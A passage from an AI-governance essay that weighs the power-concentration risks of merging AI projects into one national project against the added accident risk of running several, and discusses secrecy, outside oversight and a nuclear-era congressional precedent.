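Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. The checks on a single project would be government policies, which the people in charge could drop once they were powerful enough. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also argues that having several projects could remove much of the danger, and calls designing an institution to govern a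 single project perhaps "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history".

The best reply is that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^5, or almost 10%. One project with the same standards would run a 2% risk. Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose a national project and want the ability to halt AI development worldwide. Even so, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* they rate the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low under a national project and high if companies carry on much as they do now. They rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher under a national project.

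The 2% would rise, however, if merging removed the people who find mistakes. In this example, secrecy would have to make the single project almost five times as dangerous to cancel the advantage of merging. That is a large increase, but during the Manhattan Project one visitor noticed the danger at Oak Ridge more or less by chance, and today outside testers and rival companies find faults that a closed project might miss.

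How much secrecy conflicts with oversight depends largely on what is kept secret. A project can protect a model from theft by hiding the trained system and the methods behind it, and still tell some outsiders about its accidents, its budget and who can stop it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, showed that members of Congress could have a legal right to see nuclear secrets without making them public. But the committee also became one of the nuclear program's strongest supporters, so a committee cleared to see AI secrets would need some members or staff whose careers did not depend on the project's success.
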